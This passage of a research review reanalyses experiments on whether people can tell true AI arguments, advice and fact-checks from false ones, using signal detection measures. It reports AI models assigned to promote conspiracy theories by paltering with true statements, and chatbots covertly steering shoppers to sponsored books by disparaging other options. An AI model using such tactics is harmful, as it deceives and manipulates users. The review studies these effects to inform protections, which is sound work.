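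Very large shifts, however, were more common when the AI debunked. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI when it debunked, compared with 7% when it promoted. Treating a shift of that size as the response gives a d′ of 0.48. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But the scale may explain part of the gap. People had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall. The problem of unequal curves also arises here, because the wider spread after debunking makes d′ depend heavily on the cut-off.

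Differences in how far people's beliefs moved also look like differences in credulity towards the AI. Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, while people who used AI often moved less. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

People also did not seem to mind the AI that had misled them. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking, and people rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger. The ratings show the opposite pattern in the same paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, and the paper does not reconcile the two results, so it's best not to rely on the ratings.

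### Telling the model to be truthful

The truthfulness instruction in Study 3 cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the fall near 11. The instruction changed what the model said while the people stayed the same, so these two numbers alone are not evidence that people had become more discerning.

The model changed in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where it had instructions to promote a theory, it did not do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then

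0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives x ≈ 7.8. So weaker arguments took the effect from 11.9 to about 7.8, and the failures to promote took it from there to 4.6. By this calculation, slightly more than half of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did as it was told, although the paper's discussion attributes the reduction largely to non-compliance. The split is approximate, because the model may have balked at the least plausible theories and left the more defensible ones in the 85.2%.

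OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, behaved this way without the instruction. When told to promote a theory, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for the theory. Scoring those conversations by assigned side would suggest that people had resisted bad advice extremely well, when most of them had received good advice and followed it. An analysis by assigned side is still right for estimating how a deployed model would affect its users, but it can't show whether the result came from the model's discernment or the users'.

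A rise of 7.8 points is also large for a model restricted to accurate arguments. In all three GPT-4o studies, most of the statements the model made in favour of the theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting the theories, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. The model could mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering, by picking suggestive facts, leaving out the context and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false.

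Getting better at judging individual statements gives only limited protection against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A listener who sorted true statements from false ones perfectly would accept nearly everything in a paltering argument, and might accept the conclusion too. To resist the conclusion, the listener would have to notice what was missing, which is a different skill that a test made up of true and false statements wouldn't measure.

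### Corrections and social media posts

On average, the corrective conversation with a second AI more than undid the effect of the misleading one. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In Study 2, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level.

This is good news for anyone running such experiments, and it shows that the new beliefs could be changed back, at least within a few minutes. It is weaker evidence of discernment. The second AI was there to tell the truth, so people who believe whichever AI spoke last would have produced the same result. To distinguish discernment from credulity, a study would need to give some people an honest conversation followed by a false correction, and none of these experiments did.

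In Study 4, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. But after promotion, willingness to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these rises was clearly more than chance.

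Belief moved about equally in both directions, so it doesn't explain the gap. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. In signal detection terms, people appear to have a stricter threshold for endorsing a theory in public than for believing it, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Posts against the theories became more common, so people hadn't simply become reluctant to post. But almost all the theories were false, so we don't know whether people would be equally reluctant to endorse a true one that sounded far-fetched. If they would, the gap reflects caution about conspiracy theories rather than an advantage for truth.

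### Learning from an adviser's record

In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people first answered 30 two-choice questions alone and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser was always right and an unhelpful one always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person's first answer. According to the abstract, when people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

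All four figures come from the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, which was about the question that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI argued for the wrong answer every time, whatever its record. Under advice scoring, the 67%, the 21% and the other two figures are therefore all false-alarm rates, and there is no hit rate to compare them with.

They do allow a d′ for a different signal, "this adviser has been right so far", with "I side with it" as the response. With feedback, the rates of 0.67 and 0.21 have z values of 0.44 and −0.81, so d′ is 1.25 and c is 0.18. Without feedback, the rates of 0.38 and 0.48 have z values of −0.31 and −0.05, so d′ is −0.26 and c is again 0.18. This d′ measures how well people use an adviser's track record, not how well they recognise truth. Using a good record backfired in this test, because 67% of the people who got feedback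 on an adviser with a good record gave up a correct answer.

The same calculation works for the other conditions. Experiments 1 and 2 used a question the person was very unsure about. Experiment 3 also included hints, in which the AI named an answer without giving an argument. All the d′ and c values in the table are new calculations.

| Final conversation or hint | Followed after a good record | Followed after a bad record | d′ for the record | c |
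|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 61% | 1.37 | −0.96 |
| Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 89% | 0.06 | −1.25 |
| Confident, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 1.25 | +0.18 |
| Confident, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | 48% | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| Confident, hint with feedback (Experiment 3) | 25% | 6% | 0.88 | +1.11 |
| Confident, hint without feedback (Experiment 3) | 19% | 16% | 0.12 | +0.94 |

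Feedback changes d′, while people's confidence in their own answer and the presence of an argument mainly change c. People who were unsure followed almost anyone, but confident people were harder to persuade. A hint alone moved confident people much less than a conversation did.

People without feedback showed no sign of using the record, as in Experiment 2. Their d′ was negative, but the gap between 38% and 48% is well within chance (p = 0.35), so it isn't evidence that they preferred the adviser that had misled them. With about 48 people in each group, the 95% interval for d′ is roughly −0.76 to 0.25 without feedback and 0.73 to 1.76 with it.

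In Experiment 3, feedback left c unchanged because it raised reliance on the helpful adviser about as much as it lowered reliance on the unhelpful one. When people were unsure, reliance was already near 90% without feedback, so feedback could do little except reduce it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust as they see successes.

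People sometimes showed more discernment when rating the advisers than when deciding whether to follow them. In Experiment 2, without feedback, they estimated that the unhelpful adviser had made more errors than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed the two equally often. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but followed it 61% of the time. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have overstated the discernment in their decisions. Similarly, people who claimed to know more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but they were no better at resisting the adviser.

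### Noticing that a chatbot is steering

In Salvi and colleagues' online bookshop, software chose the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's promotion of a book gave no information about whether it would suit a reader. Although no choice of book was correct or incorrect, people could be right or wrong about whether the chatbot was promoting certain books. After choosing, they said whether they had noticed any bias or steering.

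| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported steering |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot pushes sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot pushes them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot pushes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

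Taking the neutral chatbot's 10.7% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of 1.00 for noticing the open push. d′ was 0.19 when the chatbot hid its intent and 0.99 with the warning and labels. On these figures, people had some ability to notice steering but were very reluctant to report it.

But even the neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first, so a person who reported steering there may have been right. People who reported steering then named the books they thought the shop had favoured, which gives a rough idea of how often such reports were genuine. Naming books at random would be right 20% of the time. People were right 24.4% of the time with the search engine, 37.6% with the neutral chatbot and 80.1% with the pushing one. If people who really notice steering are right 80% of the time and the rest guess, about three in ten of the reports about the neutral chatbot were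 genuine. The false-alarm rate then falls to about 8%, and d′ for noticing the open push rises from 0.48 to about 0.64. Only 43 people reported steering by the neutral chatbot, so this correction could easily be too large or too small.

The comparison has two more problems. The versions with labels and with hidden intent belonged to a second study, which ran two weeks after the first and had no neutral chatbot of its own. Also, people who have just read a warning that the chatbot will promote certain books may report steering without having detected it, so the d′ of 0.99 partly measures whether they remembered the warning.

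Noticing the steering also did little to protect people. The warning and labels raised reports of steering by 17.6 points, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. People who had used the openly pushing chatbot valued their choices about as much as everyone else did. When they could swap the book for a dollar, 37.6% kept it, compared with 30.3% to 38.7% in the other versions. That share fell by about 5 points after people learned which books were sponsored. If people had picked sponsored books only to be agreeable, more should have taken the dollar, so the chatbot seems to have changed what some people wanted, or at least what they thought they wanted.

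As with the conspiracy theories, the models persuaded people without depending on lies. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The tactics that best predicted someone choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, but it again suggests that checking individual statements would not have helped much.

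### Whether truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage in beliefs, while Jones and colleagues found one in some conditions but not others. Both groups tested persuasion through conversation on questions that mostly had clear answers, so their disagreement needs explaining.

To study truth separately from an adviser's record, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the record did not indicate whether the adviser was right in that conversation. They counted only conversations that began with a disagreement. The d′ and c values below are again new calculations from their rates.

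| Adviser and conversations | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversation (all experiments) | 82% | 60% | 0.66 | −0.58 |
| AI, last conversation (Experiments 1, 2 and 4) | 81% | 78% | 0.11 | −0.83 |
| AI, last conversation (Experiment 4 only) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human, last conversation (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |

The first two rows differ mainly because people's confidence differed. It averaged 90% before the first conversation and 47% before the last. In a model fitted to all the AI conversations, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Almost all of this difference came from people who were initially right. The AI's success rate in talking them out of the right answer was 82% at 50% confidence and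 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who were initially wrong, its success rate in correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% between the same confidence levels.

This makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues also found no advantage for the true side among unsure people. When the true side appears to win an argument, it may largely be because people hold on to something they already knew. The quiz results fit this explanation, because quiz takers with a persuader separated right advice from wrong about as well as their own knowledge would have allowed.

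Prior knowledge may not be the full explanation, though. In Experiment 3, in the early conversations without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With bare hints the figures were 25% and 32%, although people given hints were just as confident. If knowledge alone protected people, it should have protected them from wrong hints as well. Perhaps a conversation gives someone who knows the subject a chance to find the flaw in a bad argument. This result is exploratory, and the AI's advantage when it was right was absent from the first conversations in that condition (65% against 59%), so the idea needs a direct test.

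Some of the truth advantage comes from the persuader. The AI explicitly gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend a truth. Excluding those concessions from the pooled results lowered the truth advantage just enough to make it statistically unreliable. Excluding them may overcorrect, because a well-informed person may have forced the concession. Human advisers may also argue badly for answers they believe are false. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, they won 43% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer they had chosen themselves, but only 26% when arguing for one they had originally rejected.

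It is also hard to tell whether the AI argues better for an answer because it is true or because the AI would have given it anyway, since on these questions the two are almost always the same. If an AI argues best for its own default answer, truth would lose its advantage wherever the training data were wrong or a developer had biased the model. The results for human advisers are somewhat reassuring, because they were about as successful at arguing for the truth on questions they had originally got wrong (57%) as on those they had got right (55%).

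Experiment 4 doesn't establish that truth's advantage shrinks as persuaders improve, although its comparison with humans has encouraged that view. AI advisers were more persuasive, with an overall success rate of 83% against 65% for humans. Those figures include conversations in which adviser and person agreed from the start, but the gap was even larger in first-conversation disagreements (83% against 50%). In the last conversation, the truth advantage was 15 points for AI and 32 points for humans, but the difference between those advantages was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The idea is still plausible, and Jones and colleagues also cite debate experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which more skilful advisers weakened the truth advantage when a single adviser argued one side. The results from Experiment 4 are better evidence of a difference in c, since people sided with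 the AI much more readily whether it was right or wrong.

In practice, the condition about confidence matters more than the average, because people mostly consult an AI about things they don't already know, where protection was weakest in the experiments. Confidence is also an unreliable safeguard. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

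## Reading experiments in which AI advises or fact-checks

An AI adviser gives its own best answer instead of defending one researchers assigned. That answer is usually right, so people can lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice as well as by following wrong advice. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model faces this problem, as does a reader who asks a chatbot whether a headline is true.

### How people settle a disagreement with an AI

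Berger and colleagues drew their ten datasets from earlier experiments, in which 1,229 people made over 41,000 decisions. Doctors judged skin lesions and video clips of colonoscopies. Laypeople judged deepfakes, headlines and online reviews, or predicted whether an offender would be rearrested. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. As calculated earlier, these rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63.

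People were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were also too reluctant to take advice. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time, but they deferred to it only about 29% of the time.

Berger and colleagues built a model to show how much each weakness costs. Let p be a person's accuracy without help and q the AI's accuracy, on questions with two possible answers. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. There are then three ways to end up right:

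1. The person and the AI are both right, with probability pq.
2. The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person rejects the advice, with probability p(1 − q)(1 − F).
3. The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person takes the advice, with probability (1 − p)qH.

Accuracy with advice is the sum:

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Discernment (d′) and bias (c) determine H and F, since z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the adoption rates are H = 34% and F = 20%, the three terms are 0.56, 0.112 and 0.082. The person therefore ends up right about 75% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than always copying the AI.

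### Letting a second person break the tie

The alternative that Berger and colleagues propose is the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that judgement decides. Nobody has to assess the AI's advice. If the second person is as accurate as the first, then

accuracy with tie-breaking = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

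With the same numbers, this comes to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%.

The two formulas match term by term if H = p and F = 1 − p, so in the model a tie-breaker performs the same as an advice-taker with a d′ of 2z(p) and a c of zero. For the book reviews, where unaided people were right 88% of the time, an unbiased advice-taker would need a d′ of 2.35 to match a tie-breaker. For the fake hotel reviews, where they were right 51% of the time, a d′ of 0.05 would be enough.

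The formulas assume that people and AI make their mistakes independently. In the real data, the same cases were often hard for both, so tie-breakers endorsed the AI's wrong answers more often than the formulas predict. The d′ and c values for tie-breakers below are new calculations from the published rates.

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ | c |
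|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person, who judges independently | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average. The paper's abstract attributes this to people's inability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. On these rates, however, tie-breakers were hardly better than advice-takers at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They were more accurate mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and it was usually right.

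The exact values are uncertain. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer adoption from the difference between the groups. They also counted any movement away from the AI as zero. The published gaps in accuracy imply lower adoption rates for both methods. Recalculating from those gaps gives tie-breakers an advantage in d′ of about 0.24, but the difference in c is still about 0.9.

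The pooled rates imply that people were right about 69% of the time alone, 73.5% with advice and 77% with a tie-breaker, and that the AI alone was right 77% of the time. On average, the second person brought the pair up to the AI's level but not clearly above it. That may still be worthwhile where the law requires, or the public wants, a person to approve each decision.

Berger and colleagues simulated tie-breaking by combining judgements that people had made without AI. Real tie-breakers might behave differently if they knew that a colleague and an AI had already disagreed. The method also needs a second person for 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, a below-average performer gained 17 points over ordinary advice-taking when paired with a top performer, but lost about a point when paired with another weak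 performer.

### Why people look reluctant here and credulous elsewhere

People leaned towards Claude in the persuasion quiz (c = −0.40), whereas the c of +0.63 here suggests stubbornness. Much of this difference comes from scoring, because the quiz score includes every question and the +0.63 includes only disagreements. Over all trials, advice moved c by about −0.30 from people's first answers, which is close to Claude's effect in the quiz.

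Scoring does not explain everything, because Jones and colleagues also counted disagreements and still found that people mostly deferred to the AI. Their third experiment suggests that it also matters whether the AI argues for its answer. In the early rounds without feedback, c calculated from the AI's success rates was −0.41 when the AI argued for its answer and +0.57 when it only named one, although people were about equally confident in both conditions. Most of the advice that Berger and colleagues studied was also an answer without an argument, sometimes with a probability, and their c of +0.63 is close to the +0.57 in that experiment.

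People seem to change their minds when given an argument, but not when given only a verdict. The participants also differed. A dermatologist looking at a lesion has more reason to trust a first impression than someone Costello and colleagues recruited for being unsure about a conspiracy theory.

The results for AI explanations complicate this account. Four of the datasets had 16 versions in total in which the AI explained its advice, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of higher d′ or lower c in them. But many of these explanations were highlighted words, heat maps or similar examples, which could not answer a person's objections the way a chatbot can.

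### Advice in several parts

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people more of an AI's reasoning helps them spot its mistakes, as designers often hope. They recruited 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

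Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Others saw short written explanations, and some saw both additions. The share of correct decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% with the overall verdict alone to 66.9% with both additions.

The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that people followed, calculated by subtracting the override rate reported in the paper from 100%. With the plainest display, people overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and followed 56.2%. With the richest display, they overrode 35.4% and followed 64.6%. The other rates come from the published shares of each outcome, and the values of d′ and c are new calculations.

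| Display | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

From the plainest display to the richest, c fell by 0.25 (95% interval roughly 0.12 to 0.39) and d′ rose by 0.07 (−0.20 to 0.34). These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they treat every judgement as independent. People followed the AI more with the richer display, but there is no good evidence that they became better at telling when to follow it.

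Their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right half the time and people had reacted the same way, the richest display would have raised accuracy from 55.8% to only 56.4%. If it had been right a quarter of the time, accuracy would have dropped from about 50% to 46%. In the actual experiment, none of the displays raised accuracy to the 75% that people would have scored by following the AI every time.

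Showing people the separate verdicts made them follow the AI's advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. On listings where the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the AI was right on 75% of listings whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so one was hardly an independent check on the other.

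The study doesn't test whether people would heed a conflict that predicted errors, because the researchers deliberately removed the link between conflicts and errors. It also had no group without AI and didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice. The negative values of c therefore include listings on which people would have agreed with the AI anyway, and only the differences between displays are informative.

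### Fact-checks from an early ChatGPT

One of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used came from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. In January 2023, DeVerna's team asked a now outdated version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web, to fact-check 40 political headlines, half of them true. They then showed participants its replies beside the headlines.

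ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for the other 13. Many of those stories were probably too recent for it to have information about.

The fact-checks did not help people overall. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed was 4.5 percentage points smaller with ChatGPT's fact-checks than without them, though this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −10.0 to +0.9). The table below breaks the result down by ChatGPT's verdict, using estimates of the changes in belief from the paper's regression. The last column, calculated for this report, weights each change by the number of headlines and counts a rise in belief in false headlines as narrowing the gap.

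| Headline and verdict | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

ChatGPT's mistaken verdicts clearly did harm, because people believed true headlines less when it called them false. Surprisingly, its correct verdicts on false headlines did not reduce belief in them, and if anything belief rose slightly (fourth row). People believed only about three in ten false headlines without help, so belief had less room to fall, but it could still have fallen.

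The unsure verdicts are harder to judge. They raised belief in the two false headlines that received them, which is a harmful result, but from a very small sample. However, 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true, so a reader who took "unsure" as a mild reason to believe would usually have been right. The verdicts contained useful information that people did not use. A reader who rejected every headline that ChatGPT called false and believed all the others would have accepted 16 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones, a d′ of 2.12. The regression implies that people without fact-checks believed about 69% of true headlines and 29% of false ones, a d′ of roughly 1.05, and that people with ChatGPT's fact-checks had a d′ of about 0.9.

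ChatGPT's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how researchers code an "unsure" verdict. Berger and colleagues followed the original team in counting "unsure" as wrong, which gives an accuracy of 52%. Counting it as a weak "true" gives 85%.

Fact-checks written by people worked much better, widening the gap by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose to about 1.6 and c fell by about 0.2, so people became more discerning and also somewhat readier to believe. The human fact-checks were always right, gave a definite verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, and these data were collected a year later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a human rather than an AI author.

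Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Belief in headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher among those who looked than among those who didn't. This doesn't show that looking caused the difference, since people may have checked the headlines they were already inclined to believe.

Later systems are better fact-checkers. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3 and that models did better when they could retrieve relevant information. *Generative AI and health misinformation* nevertheless calls factual accuracy a major technical challenge and notes that performance varies by topic and language. In newer experiments with people, accurate AI help improved judgements of the claims under discussion. Accuracy rose by about 17 points in Wu and colleagues'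 fact-checking task, where the AI was always right, and by 21 points in an MIT Media Lab study that also looked at what happened afterwards.

### After the AI is gone

That study is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headline-image pairs were real or AI-generated fakes. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot used GPT-4o with web search, and the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged in testing, so its advice should have been nearly always right.

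During the conversations, people who had started out wrong changed their answer 81% of the time, far above the 34% that Berger and colleagues found. This fits the idea that argument overcomes reluctance. But the chatbot was hardly ever wrong, so the experiment gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, which would measure how often people follow the chatbot when it is wrong.

The result that drew attention was that accuracy on the new items, measured straight after using the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", which is incorrect because both measurements followed a conversation with the chatbot. Accuracy before each session's conversation fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7).

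Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, or 26 points in all, while accuracy on real items dropped by about 3 points, a change well within what chance could produce. The paper reports real and fake items separately only for the judgements people made after using the chatbot.

In claim scoring, with "real" as the response of interest, F rose sharply and H hardly moved. If H stays the same, any rise in z(F) lowers d′ by the full amount and c by half of it. If people began by getting 70% of both kinds of item right, H would fall from 0.70 to 0.67 and F would rise from 0.30 to 0.56, so d′ would fall from 1.05 to 0.29 and c from 0 to −0.30. Starting levels of 60% or 80% give similar changes. People called more items real, but greater credulity alone would also have raised accuracy on real items, from 70% to about 88% in this example, so it does not fully explain the drop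 in measured discernment.

It is much less clear that AI use caused the drop. No group judged the same items for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom, tiredness or harder fakes in the last session could explain it. The researchers spread 49 items across the sessions, and their analysis accounted for differences between people but not between items. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

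The data also don't establish that accuracy fell more after using the chatbot than before it. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3.5 to 20.5 if the two estimates are independent. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the result and that people partly recovered between sessions. In an earlier study of 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from these conversations, but only weak evidence that they lost skill.

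Rani and colleagues also looked for styles of conversation that might teach more. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), so the researchers recommend chatbots that ask questions rather than give answers. The correlation is weak, though, and came from a search through 21 conversational strategies. It was also measured only on fake items, so a chatbot that taught people to doubt everything would have scored just as well.

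## Deciding which component an intervention should change

A chatbot that taught people to doubt everything would leave them with fewer false beliefs. So would better judgement on their part, or a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. If an AI makes N claims and a share r of them are true, the expected number of false claims that a person believes is

false beliefs = N · (1 − r) · F, with F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

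where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance along the bell curve back into a proportion. The AI's error rate, 1 − r, determines how many false claims reach the person. Discernment and the threshold determine what share of them the person believes. An intervention can therefore aim at the model, at people's discernment or at their threshold. Claim scoring and advice scoring coincide here, because the AI is right exactly when its claim is true.

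People also make the opposite error, rejecting claims that are true:

truths rejected = N · r · (1 − H), with H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Better discernment can reduce both kinds of error, believing false claims and rejecting true ones. Moving the threshold for belief reduces one kind but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how common and how harmful each kind is.

### The best threshold

Let x be a claim's felt truthfulness, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. At x, the curve for true claims is e^(x·d′) times as high as the curve for false ones, so the odds that the claim is true are [r/(1 − r)] · e^(x·d′). Believing it is the better choice when these odds, multiplied by the cost of rejecting a truth, exceed the cost of accepting a falsehood. The two sides are equal at the best threshold:

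c* = ln(β*) / d′

β* = [(1 − r) / r] · [cost of accepting a falsehood / cost of rejecting a truth]

So β* is the odds that a claim is false, multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) sets out the same rule for decisions in general. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that the effects of base rates and payoffs on the best threshold add together, so one can cancel the other. If an AI is right nine times out of ten, but believing one of its false claims costs nine times as much as rejecting one of its true ones, then β* is 1 and the best threshold is neutral.

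An error should be judged by how much worse its outcome is than that of a correct answer. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, correct answers earn 10 points, false alarms lose 15 and misses lose 1, so a false alarm leaves a person 25 points worse off than a correct answer would, and a miss leaves them 11 points worse off. With a d′ of 2 and equal numbers of signals and non-signals, c* is 0.4. A person who uses that threshold is right 82% of the time and earns 7.5 points per decision. At a neutral threshold they would be right 84% of the time but earn only 7.1 points, so the most accurate threshold is not always the most useful.

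The table applies the rule to 1,000 claims from an AI when both errors cost the same. All the figures are new calculations.

| d′ | AI's claims that are true | Threshold (c) | False claims believed | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 (neutral) | 31 | 278 | 69% |
| 1 | 90% | −2.20 (best) | 96 | 3 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | −2.20 (unchanged) | 478 | 2 | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 (reset) | 154 | 154 | 69% |
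| 2 | 90% | −1.10 (best) | 54 | 16 | 93% |
| 2 | 50% | −1.10 (unchanged) | 270 | 9 | 72% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 (reset) | 79 | 79 | 84% |

With a d′ of 1 and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the best policy is to believe almost everything it says. Per 1,000 claims, this policy accepts about 275 more true claims than a neutral threshold would, though it also triples the number of false beliefs. Credulity towards a reliable AI is therefore reasonable, but it leaves people exposed if the AI becomes less reliable. If half the claims become false and people keep the same threshold, their accuracy falls to 52%, barely above chance.

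The best threshold also depends on discernment. The less a person can tell from a claim itself, the more they should rely on the source's record, and someone with no discernment should believe everything the reliable AI tells them. Lynn and Barrett compare this to walking more slowly through a cluttered room in the dark, where the obstacles are no more numerous or painful than in daylight but are harder to see. In their data on judging angry faces, people with lower d′ used more extreme thresholds. So when a study finds both poor discernment and strong credulity in the same people, the credulity may be a sensible response to the poor discernment rather than a second fault.

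People therefore benefit fully from better discernment only if they also adjust their threshold. Suppose training raised d′ from 1 to 2 for people using the reliable AI. Their accuracy would rise from 90% to 93% if they also became less credulous, as they then should, but only to 91% if they kept their old threshold.

### How closely people's thresholds follow reliability

People adjust their expectations to how often the information they see is true. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) randomly assigned people to a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer, so people who had seen many true headlines were more likely to accept a false one. A related preprint, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, found the same pattern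 in a replication with incentives. In both, people's expectations persisted to some extent, and Orchinik describes them spilling over into new environments. This is the danger with an AI that becomes unreliable, because people would still have the expectations they formed while it was reliable.

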